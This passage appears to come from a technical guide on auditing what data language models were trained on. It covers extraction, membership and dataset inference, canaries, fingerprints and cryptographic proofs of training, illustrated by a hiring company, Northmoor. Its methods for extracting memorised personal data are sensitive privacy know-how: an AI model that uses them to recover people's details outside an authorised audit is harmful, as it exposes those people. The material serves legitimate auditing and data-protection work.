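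An auditor with access to the parameters can run a stricter test. Before training, engineers plant a document with ten unrelated facts about an invented person, such as a shoe size and the name of a dog. After training, the auditor confirms that the model answers questions about all ten correctly, and the engineers apply the unlearning method to the document. The auditor then fine-tunes a copy of the model on five of the facts and asks about the other five. Because the facts are unrelated, the first five give no clues to the rest. If the model still answers correctly more often than one that was not trained on the document, the unlearning only hid the facts. If it does no better, the method has passed this test, but a different attack might still recover them. A real person's details may also be harder to remove than a planted document if they appear on many pages.

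An auditor can therefore accept unlearning as a safeguard that makes a person's data harder to obtain, and should describe it that way in the report. Northmoor doesn't need to rely on unlearning for its ranking model, which is small enough to retrain, but it may have to for its vendor's language model. If the vendor tells an applicant that it has deleted their data, Northmoor's auditor should ask whether the vendor deleted the source files, filtered the model's answers or retrained the model, and report only the step for which the vendor can produce evidence.

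## Testing a model for traces of its training data

When a vendor won't share its training files, an auditor can look for traces of them in the model. The auditor can try to make the model reproduce a text (extraction), check how well it predicts one record (membership inference) or a whole collection (dataset inference), or look for a unique string that someone planted in the data before training (a canary). The results are easy to misread because a test that rarely gives false alarms in the laboratory may give many in a real dispute.

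### Why a model can reveal its training data

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, or prediction error, on a text of T tokens is:

loss = −(1/T) × the sum of log p(token) over all T tokens

Training raises the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next in its training data, and much of this improvement carries over to similar texts. A model trained on thousands of CVs will predict "references available on request" even in CVs it wasn't trained on. But no general pattern predicts a referee's phone number. If the model gives the correct digits a high probability, its parameters must contain information about that number. Researchers call this memorisation.

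Repetition makes memorisation much stronger. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted 7,814 documents into the training data of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and repeated a late stage of its training. They compared the result with the institute's own model, which had trained on the same data in the same order except for the insertions. One copy of a research paper made each of its tokens about 2% more likely on average, while 32 copies made them about twice as likely. The effect faded as training continued. For documents inserted early, at most 21% of the initial effect remained at the end of the stage.

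### Extracting text

To test for extraction, the auditor gives the model the opening of a document and compares its continuation with the original. Web search has to be off, or the model may copy a page it has retrieved.

A long match is convincing because it is unlikely to be a coincidence. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) estimates the chance of a coincidence as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. A UK mobile number has nine digits after the "07", which allows a billion numbers, so the chance of producing the referee's number by luck in 100 prompts is about 1 in 10 million. If the prompts already contained all but the last two digits, only 100 numbers would be possible, and a match within 100 attempts would prove nothing.

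Researchers have also extracted long passages of books from language models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that some of Meta's Llama models had memorised certain popular books so thoroughly that the researchers could reconstruct one from a single opening passage. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes tests of fourteen books on four commercial models. The output often matched the start of a book almost word for word and then diverged. The researchers call their results a loose lower bound on what the models had memorised, since a better prompt might have produced more.

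Extraction cannot show how the developer obtained the text, such as whether a novel came from a pirated or a purchased copy. The referee's phone number might have come from a company website instead of the CV.

### Testing one record

Most training records leave too weak a trace for extraction. Membership inference looks for a smaller effect, an unusually low loss. The auditor calculates:

score = expected loss if the record had been absent − actual loss

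Suppose the vendor's model has a loss of 2.31 on an applicant's CV, and similar models trained without that CV have an average loss of 2.40. The score is the difference, 0.09. If it exceeds a threshold that the auditor set in advance, the auditor flags the CV as a probable member of the training data. A low loss alone would not be enough to flag it, because some CVs are so conventional that any model predicts them well.

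Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the method in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) and tested it on hospital discharge records, among other data. Researchers usually call these tests attacks because a person's presence in such a dataset can itself be sensitive.

Two rates describe how well a test works. The true positive rate is the share of members that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. Neither is the probability that a flagged record is a member, because that also depends on how common members are among the records tested. Consider a test with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%, applied to 10,000 CVs:

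| | Half are members | One in a hundred is a member |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 250 of 5,000 | 5 of 100 |
| Non-members flagged | 50 of 5,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Chance that a flagged CV is a member | 83% | 4.8% |

An auditor who reports only that the test "has a 1% error rate" could be wrong about 95% of the people named as members. The auditor also has to justify the assumed share of members, which is often what the parties dispute.

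### The dispute over false positive rates

To measure a test's false positive rate, researchers need records that they know were not in the training data. Many early studies used texts published after the model's training cutoff, and several reported good results. But later texts also differ from earlier ones in content. A CV from 2026 mentions newer software and more recent employers, so a test could sort CVs by date without detecting whether the model was trained on them. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by some of their own group, which found that the texts used in training in such studies were easy to tell from the others without the model. Simple classifiers that read only the texts outperformed the published tests.

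In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these differences matter. They built matched sets of members and non-members for OLMo 2 models, then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones. They summarised each test by its AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without matching, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, in either direction. On one collection of mathematical web pages, one test's AUC rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31. An auditor therefore can't correct for poor matching by subtracting a standard amount.

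Zhang and colleagues argue that better matching would still not solve the problem. The relevant false positive rate is the chance that a model trained without the disputed record would produce the same result. Testing one finished model on many other records does not measure that chance. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain CV would predict it well by luck, while predicting other CVs badly. A test on a thousand other CVs would suggest a false positive rate of zero, when the rate for this CV is 50%. Measuring the rate directly requires retraining the model repeatedly without the CV, which an outsider cannot do with a commercial model.

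Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts doesn't work either, because other people write about the published version. In their example, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found that tests often flagged data that wasn't in the training set but closely resembled data that was. For Northmoor, that might mean flagging an applicant whose CV was never used, because the training data included a similar one from a colleague with the same job history.

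The argument is convincing when an outsider accuses the developer of a closed model, but it is much less of an obstacle when a company tests its own model. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) separates these two situations and gives data protection impact assessments as a reason for internal tests. The test is easiest to run properly when the auditor has the training files. Northmoor knows which CVs it used and can retrain its small ranking model without some of them, so it can measure both error rates. The results would show how much the model leaks, which is also relevant to the EDPB's test of whether a model is anonymous.

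Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence against a closed model: extraction of long passages, randomly chosen canaries and watermarks.

### The strongest recent results

Membership inference had performed poorly on language models, but until 2025 it was unclear whether this was because researchers were using versions that needed little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a compute-intensive version in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on random subsets of web text to compare each record's loss in models trained with and without it. For models trained once through a typical amount of data, the attack's AUC never reached 0.7. Training a smaller model twice on half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

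Hayes and colleagues tested whether they could identify records that were in the training data of one of their models. Of the 1,000 records with the highest scores, 713 were in the training data, but the researchers could not realistically extract any of them from the model. Even the easiest would have required about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An auditor should not report a membership result, which concerns whether a record was in the training data, as proof that the model can reproduce a person's data.

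Shi and colleagues tested larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, using 18 methods that do not require thousands of training runs. The best method averaged an AUC of 0.68. Average performance improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then almost levelled off. The more effective methods did much better on curated mathematics problems, averaging 0.86, against 0.59 on other data. The number of copies in the training data did not explain the gap.

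Banaei and colleagues had a comparison model that differed only in the inserted documents, an advantage no real auditor will have. They paired similar documents and flipped a coin to decide which one in each pair to insert. For new documents inserted once, the inserted document showed the larger gain in 85% of 4,832 pairs. But with a single threshold for all documents, their main test caught only 3.8% of inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate, and an adjusted version caught 8.8%.

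They had more success with some kinds of text. With a separate threshold for each source, the main test caught 52% of short posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of research papers. It also did better with research papers that they had inserted several times:

| Copies in the training data | Papers caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
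| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The later rows are based on about 100 pairs each, so they are approximate, but they suggest that an auditor is more likely to detect a CV posted on eight websites than one sent to a single employer. CVs are short and follow similar formats, which might make them easier to detect, but none of these studies tested CVs. All three studies depended on knowing the training data, so they cannot show how well the tests would work on the much larger closed models that companies like Northmoor's vendor sell.

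### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many records. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The auditor calculates several membership scores for the disputed records and for similar records that the developer could not have used. The auditor then uses part of each set to find the best way to combine the scores, and runs a statistical test on the rest. The test produces a p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the developer had used neither set.

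Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, when they used their near-perfect comparison model. They needed 87 pairs when they used a public version of the model from before the insertions, which an auditor might realistically have.

Finding similar records for the comparison is the hard part. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that authors rarely keep suitable unpublished work, and that a dishonest claimant could deliberately choose records that make the developer look guilty. It proposes generating artificial records, but these can also differ from the originals. A larger sample doesn't fix a mismatch between the records being compared. Banaei and colleagues compared Stack Exchange posts with groups of 13 research papers that they had not inserted into the training data, and the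 test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, found that the data itself can supply fair comparisons, because web pages and code often contain random strings such as file hashes and shortened links. An auditor can generate any number of other strings in the same format and check whether the model assigns the real ones a higher probability. Tests on open models with known training data produced no false positives. The method partly answers Zhang and colleagues, because chance selected the real string and the auditor can reproduce the selection afterwards. However, people copy hashes and links from page to page, so the model may have learned one from outside the disputed dataset.

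Most of these methods need the probability of each token, which many commercial services do not provide. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) proposes a test that uses only the model's text answers. The auditor briefly fine-tunes the model on part of the disputed collection, then compares how its answers change on the rest with how they change on text known not to be in the training data. The vendor must offer fine-tuning, and the auditor still needs suitable text for the comparison.

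### Canaries and watermarks

A canary avoids the problem of comparison because its owner creates the alternatives before publishing anything. Suppose a news site generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in its pages. When a new model appears, an auditor calculates the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the training data did not include the published string, the chance that it ranks first is 1 in 1,000. In general, the chance that it ranks among the top k of N strings is at most k/N.

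This holds for any model, because the randomness comes from the lottery, not the training. But the string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere, and the site should deposit the full list with a third party beforehand to show that it did not pick the string afterwards. The site should also report every test, because if it tests 50 models that were not trained on its data, the chance that at least one ranks the string first is about 5%.

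Northmoor could use the same idea to check its vendor's promise not to train on prompts. It could write 300 pairs of invented CVs, flip a coin to choose which CV in each pair to send to the vendor, and keep the other. When the vendor releases its next model, the auditor would compare how much the loss on each CV has fallen since the previous version. If the vendor had not trained on the CVs, the one Northmoor sent should show the larger fall in about half the pairs, and the chance of this happening in 180 or more of the 300 would be less than 1 in 1,000. The test would need token probabilities from both models, and might miss the training if the vendor used each CV only once among trillions of other tokens.

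The main weakness of canaries is that somebody has to plant them in advance. A developer's filters may also delete random-looking strings, and paraphrasing removes them. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes canaries that instead steer what a model writes about in response to certain questions. These canaries still gave an AUC above 0.86 after the whole text was paraphrased.

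A watermark spreads the signal through ordinary prose. The owner's software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones. If a model trained on the text later uses too many green words, the auditor can calculate the probability of that happening by chance. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green tokens where about nine would be normal, which has a probability of roughly 7 in 100 trillion. They report that such traces can be detected when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. But the method changes the owner's wording, so Northmoor could hardly use it on its applicants' CVs.

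### Fingerprints in fine-tuned models

*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a test for data that nobody marked in advance. The test is for cases where a company fine-tunes a model on somebody else's specialised dataset and disguises the fact. The auditor needs only the model's text answers and a sample of the owner's data.

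The auditor starts with blank or very general prompts, because a prompt about medicine would produce medical answers from almost any model. Software then alters the answers and uses them as new prompts, until the auditor has about 2,000 answers. A score from 0 to 1 measures how similar the answers are to the owner's data in meaning and wording. The auditor reports that the data was used only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is above 0.5.

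Huang and colleagues tested three models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters on two medical datasets and one dataset of US court decisions. Averaged over the range of thresholds that worked well, the test had a true positive rate of 95.62% and a false positive rate of 4.38%. At those rates, if one in ten accused companies had used the data, about 29% of the positive results would be wrong.

The test also worked when the researchers tried to disguise the source of the training data. When they fine-tuned models on a paraphrased version of doctors' online conversations, the models' answers scored between 0.53 and 0.67 against the originals and no more than 0.45 against similar conversations written by ChatGPT. Scores stayed above 0.6 when the researchers trained a second model to imitate the first. They also fine-tuned a commercial model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, on 3,000 medical texts, and it scored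 above 0.76 against the correct source and about 0.42 against another.

These figures are much better than those for membership inference, but the task is easier. Fine-tuning concentrates training on a few thousand similar texts, and the alternative datasets came from visibly different sources, such as Arizona court decisions instead of Delaware ones. Huang and colleagues also set their thresholds on the same datasets, so accuracy on new ones could be lower. They acknowledge that the evidence is weaker when two datasets are very similar or when the disputed data is a small part of a larger mixture.

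The test identifies a source but not which of its records the company used. One model scored 0.72 against the conversations it had trained on and 0.69 against other conversations from the same website. If Northmoor had licensed half of an agency's profiles and the agency accused it of using the other half too, this test could not settle the dispute. The test could also expose people in the training data. In some tests, the same prompts recovered more than a fifth of the personal details the researchers looked for, so an auditor would need permission to collect the model's answers and a plan for deleting them.

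### What an auditor can report

| Test | What the auditor needs | What a clear positive supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Text answers and the original | The model can reproduce this passage | Which copy the developer used, and whether it had permission |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities and a very similar model trained without the record | This record is more likely to have been in the training data | Whether a similar record caused the result |
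| Dataset inference | Usually token probabilities, and well-matched records that the developer never had | The developer trained on some of this collection | Which records, and how many |
| Canary | Usually token probabilities, and a string planted at random beforehand | The planted string reached the training data | Whether the rest of the site did, and by what route |
| Distributional fingerprint | Text answers and a sample of the source | The fine-tuning data came from this source or one much like it | Which records, and whether a licence covered them |

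An auditor learns much less from a negative result than from a positive one. Suppose there is an even chance that a CV was in the training data, and the test with a 5% true positive rate does not flag it. The probability that the CV was there falls only from 50% to 49%, because the test misses 95% of the CVs that were used. It may miss a CV because the developer used it only once, early in training, or paraphrased it first. An output filter or incomplete unlearning can also hide memorised text.

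A negative result means more if the auditor knows what the test would have caught. The vendor could plant invented CVs in a training run, some once and some eight times, and have the auditor test for them. The auditor could then report, for example, that the test found 80% of the CVs planted eight times, 5% of those planted once, and none of the applicants' CVs. That would be fair evidence that the applicants' CVs were not repeated many times in the training data, but almost no evidence that they were not used once. To establish that a CV was absent, the auditor would need complete training records, or a proof from the developer that covers all the data it used.

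## Cryptographic proof of what a model was trained on

A developer that wants to show it didn't train on a record could let an auditor inspect its training files, but these may contain other people's personal data, licensed material or trade secrets. Cryptographers have therefore looked for ways for a developer to prove a claim about its training data, such as "we used only the files on this list", without showing the auditor the data.

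### Commitments, Merkle trees, proofs and attestation

A commitment is a short fingerprint, usually made from hashes, that a developer publishes to fix a dataset in advance. A Merkle tree commits to many records by hashing them, then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. To prove that a CV is among 20,000 in the tree, the developer supplies about 15 hashes, which the auditor combines with the CV's hash to recalculate the root.

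A zero-knowledge proof convinces an auditor that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a developer could prove that a secret file matches the published fingerprint and contains no email addresses. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a report of the software it loaded. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, so the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

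### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the idea of a "proof of training data". In this scheme, the developer gives the auditor its data, its code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the paper proposes checks that need less.

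The first check makes it hard to invent a false dataset after training. The developer hashes every record and combines the hashes into a random seed, which determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the records. Changing one character in one record would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't easily find a second, less objectionable dataset that would explain the same model.

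The auditor then uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. If the developer says it trained on certain records between the sixth and seventh checkpoints, the model's loss on a sample of them should fall most at the seventh. If something looks wrong, the auditor repeats the training between two checkpoints and compares the resulting parameters with those of the later checkpoint.

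Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Excluding any retraining, the new checks required about 1.3% as much computation as the original training when the auditor sampled 1% of the records. They detected when developers joined two training runs together or made up checkpoints by averaging real ones.

Secret additions are harder to catch, because the auditor can't measure the loss on records nobody has disclosed. Retraining the right segment revealed the extra data, but a developer who added a modest amount in only a few segments would go undetected. The researchers say their method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations. It would probably also miss a few hundred extra CVs. The auditor also has to see the data and the model, which many vendors want to avoid.

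### Verifiable fine-tuning, step by step

In October 2025, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, proposed a scheme that hides the data and proves each training step. It covers a common kind of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and trains small extra matrices. A number called the rank sets the size of these matrices. If Northmoor's vendor fine-tuned its language model on 200,000 pairs of questions and answers, the size of the largest dataset in the paper, it would go through these steps:

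1. **Dataset commitment.** The vendor hashes each pair together with labels for its source, licence and preprocessing, and builds a Merkle tree. It publishes the root and a hash of the starting model.
2. **Policy.** The vendor writes a manifest of permitted licences, training settings and quotas, such as no more than 600 medical items in each pass through the data. It publishes the manifest's hash before training.
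3. **Sampling.** Each training step uses 64 pairs. The vendor can publish a seed that lets the auditor work out which pairs these are, or keep them secret and prove that they are all in the tree and within the quotas.
4. **Training.** For each step, the vendor's software proves that it calculated the change to the parameters as the manifest requires. Hashes link each version of the model to the next, so the vendor can't skip or insert a step.
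5. **Verification.** The software combines the proofs into one, and the auditor checks it against the published hashes.

These proofs work with whole numbers, so the software has to round the model's calculations and look up approximate values for some functions. This makes the model slightly worse. The decline is usually measured by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a 2.2% increase in perplexity means the loss is about 0.022 higher.

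| | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one training step | 16.8 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| Peak memory | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Increase in perplexity | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Time to check the final proof on a laptop | 0.181 seconds | 0.183 seconds |

The final proof is 4.1 MB, or 5.7 MB with another proof type. One pass through 200,000 pairs takes 3,125 steps, so proving the steps one after another at rank 8 would take about 15 hours.

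Akgül and colleagues conclude that verifiable fine-tuning is feasible today, but their paper leaves some doubt. They give the ranks but not the name or size of the model they fine-tuned, and they describe a pass of 10,000 steps, which doesn't match their dataset and batch size. The proofs also seem surprisingly fast. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) needed 41 to 59 seconds on one GPU to prove how models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters process a single text of 512 tokens. Each step in Akgül and colleagues' scheme covers up to 256 times as much text and also calculates the parameter updates, on a server with at most four GPUs. A more efficient proof system might explain part of the difference, but the model may also have been much smaller. Someone needs to repeat the experiment on a named model.

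### What the proof assumes

If the scheme works as described, the auditor knows that the vendor made the final model from the stated starting model, using only committed records whose labels satisfy the policy. But whoever prepared the data also wrote the labels. If someone had labelled the 20,000 research-only profiles in Northmoor's file "commercial use permitted", the proof would still pass. Nor can a label reading "consent obtained" show that an applicant felt free to refuse.

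The proof also doesn't cover how the vendor trained the starting model. If that model learned from scraped CVs, the fine-tuned model did too. A list of hashes also doesn't reveal whether a particular applicant is in the committed data, because a copy of their CV with one extra space has a different hash. To find out, somebody has to search the actual records, or the vendor has to prove the result of a search.

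Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) propose zero-knowledge audits of AI systems in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. They point out that an auditor using these proofs no longer has to trust the developer to be honest about the calculation, but must instead trust the cryptography and the link between the proof and the right files. They also warn that a company could obtain a proof for one model and run another, and compare this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran differently during tests.

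An auditor could check the labels by combining the proof with random sampling. After the vendor publishes the root, the auditor picks 59 of the 200,000 records in the tree at random, and the vendor reveals them with the hashes that prove they are in it. The auditor then traces each record's consent or licence to its source. Because the root is already published, the vendor can't replace a problematic record. The training proof also rules out an undisclosed dataset, which solves the completeness problem for that fine-tuning run. If all 59 records pass, the auditor can put the same 5% upper limit on the fault rate as for Northmoor's CVs.

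Another approach is to have a trusted organisation, such as a hospital, vouch for the dataset. In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority signs a description of the data. The model's provider then proves that it has a valid signature and ties it mathematically to the change in the model's parameters. The proof does not cover the training steps, so it is very fast, taking about 1.5 seconds on a laptop for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 800 medical examples. But the paper's security analysis concentrates on forged signatures. A provider with a genuine signature could apparently train on other data and create the same tie. The signature is also only as reliable as the authority's own checks.

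### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Developers pretrain large models on trillions of tokens, far more than any of these experiments used. At 16.8 seconds a step, proving the fine-tuning scheme's calculations for one trillion tokens would take about four years on one server. Many servers could share the work, but pretraining changes all the parameters, so proving each step would also take much more computation.

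Systems that prove full training steps have handled only small models. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen takes 882 seconds per step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters, and ZKAudit takes 328 seconds per step for one with 3.5 million. At Kaizen's speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take six months, and the actual time would be longer because GPT-2 is twelve times larger than Kaizen's model. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques.

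Their own scheme avoids the problem by having the vendor commit to a finished model and then prove its loss on texts the auditor chooses. They estimate 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, by adding up times for separate operations on artificial data. An auditor could use the loss in a membership test, knowing that the vendor hadn't altered it or switched models. But the loss is still only statistical evidence about the training data, with the same risk of false positives.

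### Attested hardware

Hardware attestation is more promising for large models because the chip doesn't have to prove each calculation. The developer trains the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. The program hashes the data while reading it, and the chip signs a report that identifies the program, the data and the finished model. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a version that covers data preparation and training on ordinary processors and GPUs.

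Older hardware protects only the main processor, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers it often impractical to train large models entirely on that processor. Its method runs the heavy calculations on an unprotected GPU and uses the protected processor to recheck a random selection of them. Nvidia's newer chips extend the protection to GPUs and the connections between them, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that protected training can still add substantial overhead.

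Attestation could also reveal whether a service switched models after the audit, since the chip can report which model is loaded. However, a flaw in the chip could undermine every report it signs. The survey also leaves open what attestation can guarantee for people whose data was used in training, because the finished model may still leak their information.

### Licence records in Aegon

*Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, April 2026) proposes a system for recording licences to web content so that nobody can change them later without detection. An AI developer asks a broker for access to a page. The broker issues a signed token, which states whether the licence allows training, and enters the transaction in a ledger. The publisher's server checks the token before sending the page, and the publisher then records the page's hash. The broker regularly publishes the root of a Merkle tree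 covering the ledger, so an auditor can confirm that a licence dated March was in the ledger in March. For AI agents on Android phones, a security chip signs a receipt for each page.

The vendor in the fine-tuning example could put the transaction number in each record's licence label. An auditor could then look up the sampled records in the ledger. This would be much better evidence than a label alone, but it wouldn't show that the publisher had the right to license a freelance photographer's picture.

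The broker also has to be honest and keep its signing key safe. Developers report their own use of the content and can omit some uses. A developer could obtain a page for search, report that use correctly, and then copy the text into a training set without reporting it. Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge this and say that proving content was not used for training is an open problem. Their paper sets performance targets, such as checking a token in under 10 milliseconds, but has no measured results.

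### Using these proofs in an audit

Scaramuzza and colleagues expect auditors to consider a proof alongside other evidence before issuing a certificate, but they name no regulator that accepts such proofs. Their own measurements cover only inference, when a model produces answers, for models with up to 3.5 million parameters. The fine-tuning researchers tested their scheme in a simulated audit. Existing audit programmes rely mainly on documents, interviews, samples and logs.

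The GDPR lets controllers choose their evidence of compliance, so a company could include a cryptographic proof. The regulator would then need someone who could read the manifest and the code to check that the company had proved something relevant to data protection law, not just that every record had a licence label.

Northmoor's auditor doesn't need cryptographic proof for the ranking model, because Northmoor can open its training files. For the vendor's language model, the auditor could ask the vendor to deposit a dated Merkle root for each training snapshot with a third party, which takes much less work than a training proof. If a dispute arose later, the vendor could show that the files it produced were the same ones it had committed to, but not that it had trained on nothing else.
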